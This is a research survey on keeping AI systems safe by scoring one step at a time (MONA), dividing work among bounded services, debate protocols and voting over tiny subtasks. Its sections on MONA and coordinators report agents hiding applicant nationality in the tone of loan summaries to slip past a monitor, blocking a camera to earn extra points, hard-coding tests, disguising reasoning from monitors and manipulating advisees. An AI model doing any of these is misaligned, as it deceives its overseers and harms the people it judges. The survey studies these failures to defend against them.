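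Ordinary training pushed the agent's reward above 0.4 while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers switched only the nationality on an application, the agent's performance fell sharply, which shows that it was using nationality. It had hidden this information in the tone of its summaries. For one applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary of the Welsh version described a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the summary of the English version warned that the margin needed careful consideration. MONA agents reached a reward of roughly 0.4 and stopped there, and switching the nationality did not affect their performance. The extra reward from ordinary training was exactly the part that depended on discrimination.

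The third environment is a toy four-by-four grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point per box, so it can score higher by using a box to block the camera and then pushing both boxes in. The researchers based approval on how much reward a well-behaved agent could expect from each position. Blocking the camera doesn't help a well-behaved agent, so doing that earns no extra approval.

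In this setting, they could vary the training horizon, meaning how many moves ahead training looked. With a horizon of one move, the agent behaved as intended. It began to cheat once the horizon was long enough to connect blocking the camera with the extra points. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it was still both competent and honest at horizons of roughly five to fifteen moves, as Lindner recalled. Random errors are a mild fault, and a judge with a consistent bias towards the first moves of a cheat would be much worse. Lindner called it an open question whether such biases exist.

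There is little independent evidence on MONA. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data that the MONA team had released for a neural-network version of the grid, but did not repeat the full training. The data confirmed that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA, where it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect judge with simple learned ones. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for a tiny fraction of the original number of steps, and, as Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The result is therefore very weak evidence about whether MONA is safe with a realistic judge.

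The original team also reports a failed experiment. They expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude to keep prices low in repeated auctions. The agents tried various ways of signalling to each other but never settled on one, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

### The judge's foresight

The judge has to score each step on whether it seems sensible beforehand. If the judge scores it after seeing the results, the approval will reflect the later reward, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

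Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options between those extremes. The most cautious judge asks whether the step would help if the judge had to finish the job. A less restrictive one asks whether the step would help the agent finish it, without watching what the agent does next. A judge could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice that a loan summary secretly encodes nationality, correctly predict a high score, and raise the approval without saying why. Running the rest of the job in a simulator is riskier still. The researchers tried something close to this with the loans, basing approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to sway that copy through the summary's tone, and the cheating returned.

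A judge is therefore dangerous when they can foresee a good result but not how it will come about. Filan gave the example of an AI that proposes a new corporate structure. The judge can tell that the structure will make money, but not that the money will come from something shady. A judge who knew less would see no reason to approve it, and one who knew more would reject it. Lindner thought this partial foresight unlikely when a person imagines the steps one by one, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

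Relying on the judge's foresight also limits what the system can learn. In 2016 Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo baffled experts with Move 37 in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have difficulty learning such a move, because no judge would have approved it in advance. But they prove that MONA can beat imitation. If the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each possible step, a perfectly trained MONA system earns at least as much reward as the expert. It is unknown how far it could surpass the expert on real work. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgments of a good amateur to find out.

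Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, was much more pessimistic about the cost, calling it "potentially infinite" for AI powerful enough to matter. He assumed a future kind of AI that learns more like a human brain, and warned that his argument might not apply to language models.

In early 2025 the MONA team advised against using the method on the systems of the time, because people could still detect and fix their cheating. That advice looks weaker now that a version of Claude Mythos has followed a plan with at least two steps, obtaining the answers to its task and then disguising the fact.

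### Cheating within a step

MONA does not prevent cheating that fits inside one step. In the programming exercise, the agent can write thorough tests and then write code that recognises each of the ten inputs and returns the expected answer. Lindner said this sometimes happened. The penalty for long code was meant to discourage it, since a list of ten special cases usually takes more characters than a real solution. In the worked example, where a real solution takes 200 characters, a hard-coded one of 150 would score 0.70 instead of 0.60, and training would reinforce the hard-coding.

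Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of what each action can influence to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The same proof shows that the agent does have an incentive to control the judge's approval of the current step, for example by making a poor step sound promising. According to *Proof-of-Use* (2025), judging the steps of a model's reasoning has a similar weakness, because models can learn to disguise their reasoning from a monitor.

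The case for MONA is that cheating within a single step is easier to catch. A commenter in *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback* argues that fooling a person about the result of a weeks-long task is clearly easier than fooling them about a single step. That seems right when the step is a short piece of text. But Byrnes considers a step in which an AI thinks for five hours, cut off from the internet, and then proposes sending an email. Training on the proposal alone would reward any thinking that led to a better-looking proposal, including making plans, inventing strategies and working out how the auditors decide. The system would learn most of the skills needed for a dangerous plan without anyone rewarding it for acting in the outside world.

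Lindner suggests making each step as long as possible, provided the model could not cause a catastrophe within it or set up something that people couldn't undo. For example, an agent might work for an hour before a judge reviews its approach, whereas ordinary training would let it run for a day and then score the result. The safe length shrinks as models get faster and more capable.

### Training that ignores the future

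A system trained without regard to later rewards can still act in ways that bring them about. The simplest way is luck. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths, where the reward arrives in three instalments:

| | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | +1 | −10 | +100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

A system that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and gets the best total, while one that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9 and takes the lower path. So shortening the horizon doesn't reliably reduce what a system achieves in the long run. Similarly, the first move of a long cheat could happen to look good on its own. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than a system that searches for cheats, but they offer no guarantee because it could still happen.

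Selection among systems can more systematically produce behavior that sacrifices current reward for future reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had small learning programs play a game against their own past choices. Cooperating lowered a program's score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the discount γ to 0, so the programs should have considered only the current round and never cooperated. With this training alone, they almost never did. But when the researchers trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, cooperation often became the dominant behavior. The selection process favored programs that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation, even though each program's training ignored future rewards.

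Even without that selection, programs trained with a different method, Q-learning, learned to cooperate 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. A program that cooperated in one round had usually cooperated in the round before, so cooperation tended to coincide with high rewards, and the program learned to assign it a high value. Moving the programs between copies of the game, so that each one's investment benefited another, largely removed the effect. This didn't work well in a simulated news recommender.

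*Non-myopia stories* extends the point to the tuning that engineers do by hand. A company might train twenty models with MONA and release the one that gets the best results on month-long projects. That choice selects for long-range results, which is the kind of pressure MONA was supposed to rule out, though it is far weaker than the pressure from millions of training updates.

A general model also has tendencies from its other training. In one run of the loan experiment, the MONA team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still conveyed nationality covertly through its tone. The team suspects that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to mention nationality openly, and that it therefore signalled nationality indirectly. Such tendencies can also help. In early versions of the programming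 exercise, the model was so unlikely to cheat that even ordinary training produced honest agents.

MONA can remove some bad habits. In the grid world, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so. This worked because the agent showed the habit during training and received less reward for it than for the alternative. The judge couldn't penalize a learned goal that had no effect on the agent's steps during training, and the researchers say that MONA doesn't directly address such goals.

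Some drift also happens after training has finished. In *LCO* (2026), researchers had language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, repeatedly rewrite tweets to get more engagement. In 50–80% of the runs without safeguards, the tweets became more toxic. Nobody updated the models between rewrites, so short-sighted training could not have corrected them along the way. The drift built up through the text that each step passed to the next.

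## Whether difficult work can be split without one part becoming a powerful agent

Scoring a system one step at a time and limiting what each subtask may use and know are useful only if someone can divide the job into steps that make sense separately. Designing a bridge can probably be divided this way, because engineers have long experience of doing so. But people want powerful AI most for jobs that nobody yet knows how to do, and critics of Drexler's proposal expected those jobs to be hard to divide. They thought most of the ability needed for such a job would end up in one part, which would then be about as dangerous as the single agent it replaced.

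### Strong parts and weak parts

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, described the objection as a trade-off, in which more powerful services are harder to make safe but less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, was sympathetic to much of it. Ngo agreed that AI services could replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built one system that could do them all, but disagreed about what would come after that.

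Soares (2022) gave a harsher version of this argument in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. The post responds to imagined proponents of a series of proposals, and Soares warns that it may portray them unfairly. He tells the imagined Drexler that either the separated systems will "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and be irrelevant, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem.

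Ngo's trade-off allows a middle range, in which services are strong enough to be useful but weak enough to manage. Soares's dilemma does not, because Soares treats the important part of intelligence as indivisible. This fits Soares's broader prediction of a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly start to carry over to many kinds of new situations while its good behaviour does not. The post gives no separate argument that intelligence can't be spread across several parts, so someone who doubts the sharp left turn has little reason to accept the dilemma in this form.

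Wei Dai gave a more concrete example in the discussion under Shah's summary. Shah had suggested that one service could warn people how disruptive a new technology would be. Dai doubted that anyone could build it, because there are few historical examples to train on and a narrow system could easily miss the consequences that make a technology new. A general reasoner might catch them, but if developers had one, it could replace many of the narrow services, and the world would no longer be the one Drexler described. Shah had no detailed answer, but observed that AI had been managing more and more complex tasks.

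Drexler replies that he never meant to limit intelligence. In a 2023 essay on "open agencies", he explained that the design specifies roles and the relationships between them, and leaves open what kind of system fills each role. "Division of labor does not imply division of competence," he wrote, and a large, arbitrarily capable model could in principle fill any role or all of them. This deals with the objection that weak parts can't do hard work. It also means accepting most of the other half of the dilemma, since some parts will then have a great deal of general intelligence.

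Drexler denies that a capable model in a bounded role must have dangerous aims. The 2023 essay describes large language models as systems that produce varied outputs on request and don't seek goals. That description fit the models of the time better than it fits models after years of heavy reinforcement learning, such as the late version of o3 that sided with its grader. A model like that would have the same tendency in any role, so Soares seems right that a sufficiently capable part still has an alignment problem. But a misaligned model that can only return a number is far less dangerous than one with a budget and a staff. Because of that difference, Drexler's proposal can still work if every role stays tightly confined, though the coordinator is the role least likely to stay that way.

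### What a coordinator needs

Ngo expected that combining services would require a broad understanding of the world. The system in charge, which Ngo calls the overseer, would also need superhuman planning ability because it would allocate other services on a large scale. It would probably need episodes of any length to carry out and monitor complex plans. Ngo accepted that training could make many services bounded and myopic, but found this much less clear for the overseer.

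The more complex tasks that narrow services can do in combination, the more dangerous a system that combines them becomes. If nearly every complex task can be done well by some combination of services, then a system that is good at finding those combinations can achieve nearly any complex aim, including its own if it has one. If such combinations usually don't exist, people will build something other than services.

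One of Drexler's two answers to this is that managing work takes less knowledge than doing it. His example, in the 2019 report, is a chemical plant, which needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, financial management and customer relations. Managing across these fields takes knowledge that overlaps only a little with the knowledge inside each one, so a coordinator could know something about every field without being the best in any of them. This seems right for a chemical plant or a bridge, where long practice has settled what each specialist hands to the next. It is less convincing for a new kind of problem, where working out what the specialists should hand to one another may be most of the work.

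The other answer is that coordination is itself a job, so people can divide it too. "Planning a workflow is an aspect of the workflow itself," as Bullock quotes Drexler. The open-agency essay has some models propose plans, other models criticise and compare them, people choose, task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and separate systems audit the results. Applied to the bridge, it might look like this:

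| Part of the coordinator's job | What it must see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Propose ways to divide the work | The whole brief | Write plans |
| Compare the plans | The brief and the plans | Criticise and score |
| Choose a plan (a person) | The plans and the criticism | Approve or refuse |
| Assign the subtasks | A description of each subtask | Call services, within a budget |
| Audit progress | Outputs and accounts | Raise an alarm |

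Only the person who chooses has both all the information and the authority to act on it. The planner has the whole brief but can only write, while the part that assigns work can call other services but needs little information about the bridge.

Assigning subtasks may not take much intelligence. Drexler's report suggests a method similar to product search in an online shop. Developers train a network to turn descriptions of tasks and services into lists of numbers, so that each task lands close to the services that do it well. The system then assigns a task by looking up the nearest services, without planning or pursuing a goal. An algorithm that Drexler cites could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million entries in milliseconds, and the Chinese company Alibaba was using it to recommend products.

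Drexler also points to a translation network in which a managing component passed each fragment of a sentence to a few of its thousands of small "expert" networks. The experts developed their own specialties during training, dividing the work in ways that Drexler calls peculiar. This is good evidence that seemingly indivisible tasks can be divided, but much weaker evidence that dividing them makes AI safe. Ngo argues that a division of labour protects people only if each part does a known job. Otherwise, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would still be unsafe in all the usual ways. The experts in the translation network are closer to lobes than to Drexler's services.

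Dividing the coordinator also addresses Ngo's point about long episodes. A plan can last for years without any system running for years, if each fresh run reads it from a document. Drexler notes that plans have to make sense to the parts that carry them out, and he would reject plans that come with poor explanations. People could then read the long-term plan, which they can't do when it is inside an agent. Constraints can still drop out of the document as it passes from one run to the next. Developers also have to avoid training the planner on how the finished bridges turn out, since that would bring back the long horizon that training on single steps removes.

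The table works less well when something goes wrong. Suppose the soil survey in the ninth week shows that the ground is softer than expected. Deeper foundations would raise the cost. Moving a pier would avoid the soft ground but narrow the channel for ships, and a lighter deck would mean running the simulations again. Whoever decides which subtasks to reopen needs the brief, the survey, the current designs and the accounts, and the decision starts work in other parts of the system. Drexler would have planners write up the three options for a person to choose from, which is fine for a decision that comes up once a month. But a large project also involves thousands of smaller decisions of the same kind. If a person has to approve each one, the work can go no faster than that person can read. If a system makes them, it has both the knowledge and the authority, so it is a coordinator in Ngo's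 sense, whatever it is called in the table.

People could still limit how much such a system spends, which subtasks it reopens and how long it runs before someone reviews its choices. These limits would make it a confined coordinator, which is better than an unconfined one but much less restricted than the simulator that only returns a number. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services, and thought the real disagreement was about how well such an overseer would compete with an undivided one. The soil survey suggests that it would compete well on projects with a few large decisions and badly on projects with many quick ones.

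### Choices left to people

Drexler expected people to keep the large decisions for themselves. The 2019 report distinguishes tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, from strategic ones. Speed can be decisive in tactical decisions, so people who insist on making them by hand will lose to people who automate them. Strategic decisions are slower, and their quality matters more than their speed. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, so a person loses little by choosing among them. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades even though it provides for rapid retaliation.

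Ngo gives the counterexample of a chief executive who gets strategic advice from one AI system and has another carry it out. Once the executive can't improve on either system's work, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The systems then merge into one that decides and acts, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

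A person who picks from a list also depends on whoever wrote the list. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a plan worth $10 million to the city. The council has a 50% chance of adopting the plan if the adviser presents the risks frankly, and a 90% chance if it plays them down. Developers who score the adviser by the average result would give the frank presentation 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the slanted one 0.9 × 10 = 9, so training would favour slanting. Drexler proposes scoring advice by the result it would have if adopted. Both presentations then score 10, so the adviser gains nothing from manipulating the council.

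This is a good fix for the incentive, but developers never see how rejected plans would have turned out, so they would have to estimate part of the score. It also does nothing about market pressure. Drexler warns that if AI developers compete for customers, the advisers people find most appealing may win, and those will often be manipulative.

Drexler thought senior decision makers would keep their authority unless forced out, because giving it up would bring growing risks for shrinking benefits. That seems reasonable for presidents and owners, but it is a poor assumption about an engineer approving the fortieth design change of the day, since nobody's status depends on that approval and skipping it saves money. A coordinator's authority in practice depends on these small approvals.

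### What a part loses when it sees less

Ngo gave the essay he was writing as an example of work that is hard to divide. Most of the time, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. The impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. Ngo couldn't see how to split the task of understanding a high-level idea among several services. If one service did all the understanding, it was unclear how it would work with a separate service that did the writing.

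A general language model avoids part of this difficulty because one run can read the sources and write the essay, but then one part is doing the whole job. The difficulty returns when there is too much material for one run, or when someone limits what the run can see for safety. Withholding information from a part prevents it from misusing that information, but also from doing any work that requires it. For example, a reviewer who sees only one paragraph of an essay can correct the grammar but can't tell whether the paragraph contradicts the introduction.

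Some recent work treats narrow inputs as an advantage in their own right. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a setup in which a model breaks a multiple-choice question into subquestions, and separate runs answer them without seeing the original. Each subquestion has to quote every fact needed to answer it and leave out the rest. In one example, the question is who is the stronger engineer, a woman who has fixed the hardest failure in a system or a man who has kept asking for help with routine tasks. Their sex is irrelevant, so a subquestion that follows the rules omits it, and the run that answers cannot be biased by it.

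The model that writes the subquestions sees everything, including each person's sex, and decides which facts are relevant. If it has the bias, it can pass it on through its choice of facts. This is the coordinator problem on a very small scale, because limiting what most of the parts know makes the result depend more on the one that knows everything.

Narrow inputs may also help a model concentrate. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) finds that models reason at less length about a problem when it appears alongside a second problem, after an earlier conversation or within a long irrelevant text than when it appears alone. Shorter reasoning isn't always worse, but this effect gives developers a reason besides safety to cut irrelevant material. To do so, someone has to be able to tell in advance which material is irrelevant. That is easy for the simulator, but Ngo complained that he couldn't tell for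 his essay until he had written it.

Limiting a system's tools can be easier than limiting its knowledge. Drexler suggests giving a system an outside resource during training, such as a good physical simulator, so that it doesn't need to develop the same ability internally. It then has to call that resource whenever it uses the ability, and people can monitor the calls. This suits a system trained for one purpose. But a general model has already learned a good deal of physics, so withholding the simulator makes its work less accurate without removing that knowledge.

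### Checking an argument piece by piece

Research on factored cognition, which divides hard thinking into easy pieces, began with experiments on people. Ought gave each participant only a small piece of a problem and a short time to work on it. The result that most influenced later work came from related experiments on debate, in which two debaters defend different answers and a less expert judge decides between them. The debaters break their arguments into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that the judge can assess directly.

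In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials in which people debated physics questions, such as how icebergs float. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could find, and they called this the obfuscated arguments problem. The debater repeatedly asserts subclaims that are each probably true if the debater's answer is right and have about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. Some of them are almost certainly false, and a false assumption can be made to support nearly anything. Even the debater doesn't know which ones are false, so the opponent can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere.

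An honest debater with a long, delicate argument is in much the same position, because the dishonest opponent can also say there must be a mistake somewhere. Checking at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, a judge who checks 50 steps has a 5% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano thought this might limit iterated amplification as well as debate, and that many important decisions don't rest on arguments short or robust enough to check this way. Their explanation, which resembles Ngo's remark about the essay, is that an expert may know the answer through concepts and instincts built up over years, and an argument that a layperson could follow step by step may look nothing like the expert's reasoning. Two honest arguments in their trials already had about 30 subclaims each with less than half of the argument written out.

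*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for the honest side to win without locating the error. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the other, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then has to pick a subclaim where Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one of her ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 0.1, and if she hides the error again in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01. Because her reward depends on the size of his mistake, she gains almost nothing by hiding the error.

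But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims at once. An honest Alice can count on winning only if she has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in those probabilities. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues originally defined stability in a way that made their main theorem wrong, and three of them found the error and fixed it in a revised version in July 2026.

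*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 90 papers support it, and Alice lists 60 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 45 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 15 of her 60. Bob checks one of the 60 at random and has at least a 15/60 = 1/4 chance of picking one she is wrong about. If Alice had instead listed 50 out of 99 papers, being wrong about just one would overturn her argument, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. So the protocol also lets Bob win by showing that an argument is this sensitive to a single error.

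The saving grows as the argument gets deeper. If Alice supports each paper with 90 further claims, and each of those with 90 more, the full argument has 90³ = 729,000 claims at the bottom. Bob's chance of following a falsehood all the way down is at least (1/4)³ = 1/64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does. The earlier protocol guaranteed this only on average across questions.

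Li and colleagues also prove that, for a problem with a given sensitivity, no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can consult but not look inside. For example, if a bridge stands only when all 200 of its members hold, one false claim is enough to make the whole argument for its safety fail. A random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding that claim, so dividing the argument has saved nothing. An engineer can improve the odds by designing the bridge to survive the loss of several members, which also makes the argument for it more stable. A proof or a computer program without such redundancy has no similar remedy, unless a machine can check it directly.

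There is also some practical evidence. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which debate helped weaker language models judge stronger ones, and large-scale mathematics training in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) extends this approach to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model does the grading. It leaves "fuzzy" tasks, whose answers can't be scored automatically, to future work, although it acknowledges that help with oversight would be most valuable there.

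All of this research divides the checking of work rather than the work itself. In the main example in Li and colleagues' paper, a single AI agent carries out an entire social science research project, and the division starts only when another system challenges one of its claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise imagine one system that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. If these methods succeed, they will make it easier to catch a powerful agent's mistakes and lies, but they won't make the agent less powerful. Whether or not they succeed, they offer little support for the original hope of factored cognition, that a crowd of limited workers could do the thinking itself.

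### Pressure to merge the parts

Even where people can divide a job, they may prefer to give it to a single agent. Gwern argued in an essay on tool AIs that agents would beat tools commercially, because a tool has to wait for a person to act on its output, and would also become more capable, because an agent can choose what to compute and look up. Ngo added that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, merging them is more efficient, and if the merged system learns new tasks quickly, developers don't have to train a new service for each one. Ngo also suspected that researchers would favour unified agents because people are used to thinking about individuals with goals.

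Ngo also argued that people don't understand how the best cognitive structures work, so a system whose modules and connections they have to specify, or even just understand, should do worse than one that learns its own. Language models have weakened this argument for now, because one model can hand a subtask to another in ordinary English, which people can read although nobody designed it as an interface. If developers found that models worked better together by exchanging strings of numbers, Ngo's argument would become stronger again, and monitoring communication between them would become much harder.

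By early 2026, Drexler thought events had supported his view. His essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* says that systems with many components have become dominant and that orchestration, the work of organising those components, has become central. It compares such systems to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, where nobody understood everything and no single agent controlled the whole. *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), an issue of the AI research newsletter Import AI, credits Drexler with foreseeing before ChatGPT that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of interacting services.

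Drexler deserves much of that credit, but Ngo was right about the faculties. The members of a typical agent team are runs of the same general model, or of a few similar ones, with different instructions. This divides the labour but not the competence, as Drexler allowed in 2023. The Moon landing is evidence for the same arrangement, because every post in those institutions was held by a person with general intelligence, who could notice a problem outside their own job and alert someone. It shows that divided roles can achieve extraordinary things, but it is little evidence that they still can when each part knows only what its subtask requires.

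Soares also worried that even if divided systems work safely, someone else may build an undivided one that improves rapidly and causes a catastrophe before the divided systems have made the world safe. This is an argument against relying on decomposition alone, and it applies to any safety measure that slows its users down. Dai raised a related problem in the exchange with Shah, and Shah agreed. The services that make the arrangement safe may be complex and depend on many simpler services, and it would be hard to stop people from using the simpler ones without the safety services.

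It is easier to give in to these pressures now than it was in 2019. Turning a translation network into a project manager would then have meant building a different system. Now a company can have the model run that checks its bridge loads manage the project as well, by giving it the brief, a budget and permission to call the other runs. The model already has the ability, so only its permissions keep it to a narrow subtask, and the people who set them are often waiting for the work and so have a reason to loosen them.

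## How mistakes in subtasks accumulate

A chain of subtasks can fail even when no part of it has an unwanted goal. Suppose the run that reads the soil survey for the bridge copies the depth of firm ground as 13 metres instead of 18. The next run designs foundations 13 metres deep, another calculates their cost, and the simulator gives a high score to a bridge whose foundations stop five metres above firm ground. Every run after the first did its own subtask properly. Limits on a run's tools and budget don't prevent such mistakes, and splitting a job into more pieces creates more places where they can happen.

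### A hundred steps at 99%

Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of completing the job. With 1,000 steps, its chance is about 1 in 23,000. If its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises to about 37%. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore lets the model do a job ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

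Mistakes accumulate in much the same way when a single agent does the whole job, because it also has to get every step right. Most real work is less strict, since some mistakes don't matter and people or programs catch others. If a checker finds and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, a model that is right 99% of the time does as well as an unchecked model that is right 99.9% of the time. Splitting the work can help here, because repeating a small subtask to check it takes little compute.

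### Voting on each step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a job into the smallest steps they could. For each step, they collected answers from fresh runs of a model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, voting ends after three answers if they all match. If one of the three differs, the lead after a fourth answer is at most two, so voting continues.

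We can calculate the chance that the right answer wins by assuming that each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that all the wrong votes agree. Having all the wrong votes agree is the worst case, because wrong votes split among several answers are less likely to beat the right one.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer winning. It contains some number j of wrong votes and k + j right ones, so its probability is p^(k+j) × (1−p)^j. Now swap every vote, right for wrong and wrong for right. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image sequence, which has probability (1−p)^(k+j) × p^j. The original is more probable than its mirror image by a factor of (p/(1−p))^k, whatever j is. Every winning sequence has exactly one mirror image, so the right answer's total chance of winning is larger than the wrong answer's by the same factor. One of them must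 win eventually, so their chances add up to 1, which gives

chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, (1−p)/p is 1/99. Raising this chance to the power of the number of steps gives the chance that the whole job succeeds. For a job of 1,048,575 steps, the results are:

| Lead needed (k) | Chance of settling on a wrong answer at one step | Wrong steps expected in the whole job | Chance that every step is right |
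|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds about one vote per step and turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. Longer jobs need only a slightly bigger lead, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

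The method depends on the subtasks being tiny. If each run did 1,000 steps, only about one run in 23,000 would get them all right, and two runs would hardly ever produce matching correct answers. The job would then cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one step per run, according to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula.

### A million moves of a puzzle

The task in the experiment was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models of 2025 usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added.

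The researchers gave each run the rules, the previous move and the current position, and it had to return the next move and the resulting position. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, because they estimated it would do the job more cheaply than the other commercial models they tried. They set k at 3, which was enough because the model's error rate was far below 1 in 100. They discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words). The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

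This is an impressive demonstration that unreliable parts can make up a very reliable whole. But the researchers supplied the plan, so the AI never had to work out how to solve the puzzle or divide it into steps. Every prompt contained a two-line strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it alone. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program could also solve the puzzle. They supplied the strategy on purpose, to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one. Ngo's doubts about splitting hard work concerned that insight, which the experiment didn't test.

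The team also tested this in a preliminary experiment on multiplication, in which some runs proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But people have known how to break up multiplication for centuries, so this is still far from planning a new kind of project.

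Meyerson and colleagues also claim that such extreme decomposition would make AI safer. Like Drexler, they argue that narrow limits on each step make a model easier to contain and audit. Separate runs on each step have less chance to collude, or cooperate on something that the people who deployed them don't want. Small models can do most of the work, so developers can avoid harmful behaviour that appears in more powerful ones. The researchers think this could reduce the risk of an uncontrollable superintelligence, and perhaps also of machines suffering.

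The experiment measured only whether the moves were correct, so it tested none of these claims. The claim about limits is sound for this puzzle, because a run that sees 20 disks and returns one move has almost no opportunity to do harm. The claim about small models is weaker, because a small model was good enough only after someone else had done the planning. In a job without a plan, a more capable model would probably have to write one, and would become the coordinator that Ngo worried about.

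### Steps the model usually gets wrong

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. Otherwise, extra votes make a mistake more likely. Suppose a model gets a particular step right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. According to the formula, the right answer has only a 23% chance of winning if the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2% if it needs a lead of ten.

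A few steps like this are enough to ruin a long job. If they make up 1 step in 10,000, a job of 1,048,575 steps contains about 105 of them. Raising k makes nearly all of those 105 come out wrong, even though it makes the other million steps almost perfect. The developers might miss this problem beforehand, because these steps lower the model's average accuracy by only about 0.006 percentage points. Before the full experiment, Meyerson and colleagues ran their model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none that it got wrong both times, but a sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing no steps of a kind that occurs once in 10,000.

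The puzzle experiment produced some correlated errors, which are mistakes that several runs or models tend to make together. At step 10,241, the system needed 18 votes to reach a decision, far more than at any other step. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some runs mistook disk 14, at the bottom of one peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The paper prints two wrong answers that both contain this misreading but record the resulting position differently, so their votes weren't counted together. The right answer still won, but it was lucky that the wrong votes were split.

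Discarding odd-looking answers helped reduce errors shared between votes. Once an answer went past about 700 tokens, the model's error rate rose from roughly 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10. If errors had been independent, no more than one or two steps in the whole puzzle should have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. The number was much higher when the researchers let a program repair badly formatted answers, and it fell when they discarded those answers instead. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, to reduce the remaining shared errors.

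### Erratic and systematic mistakes

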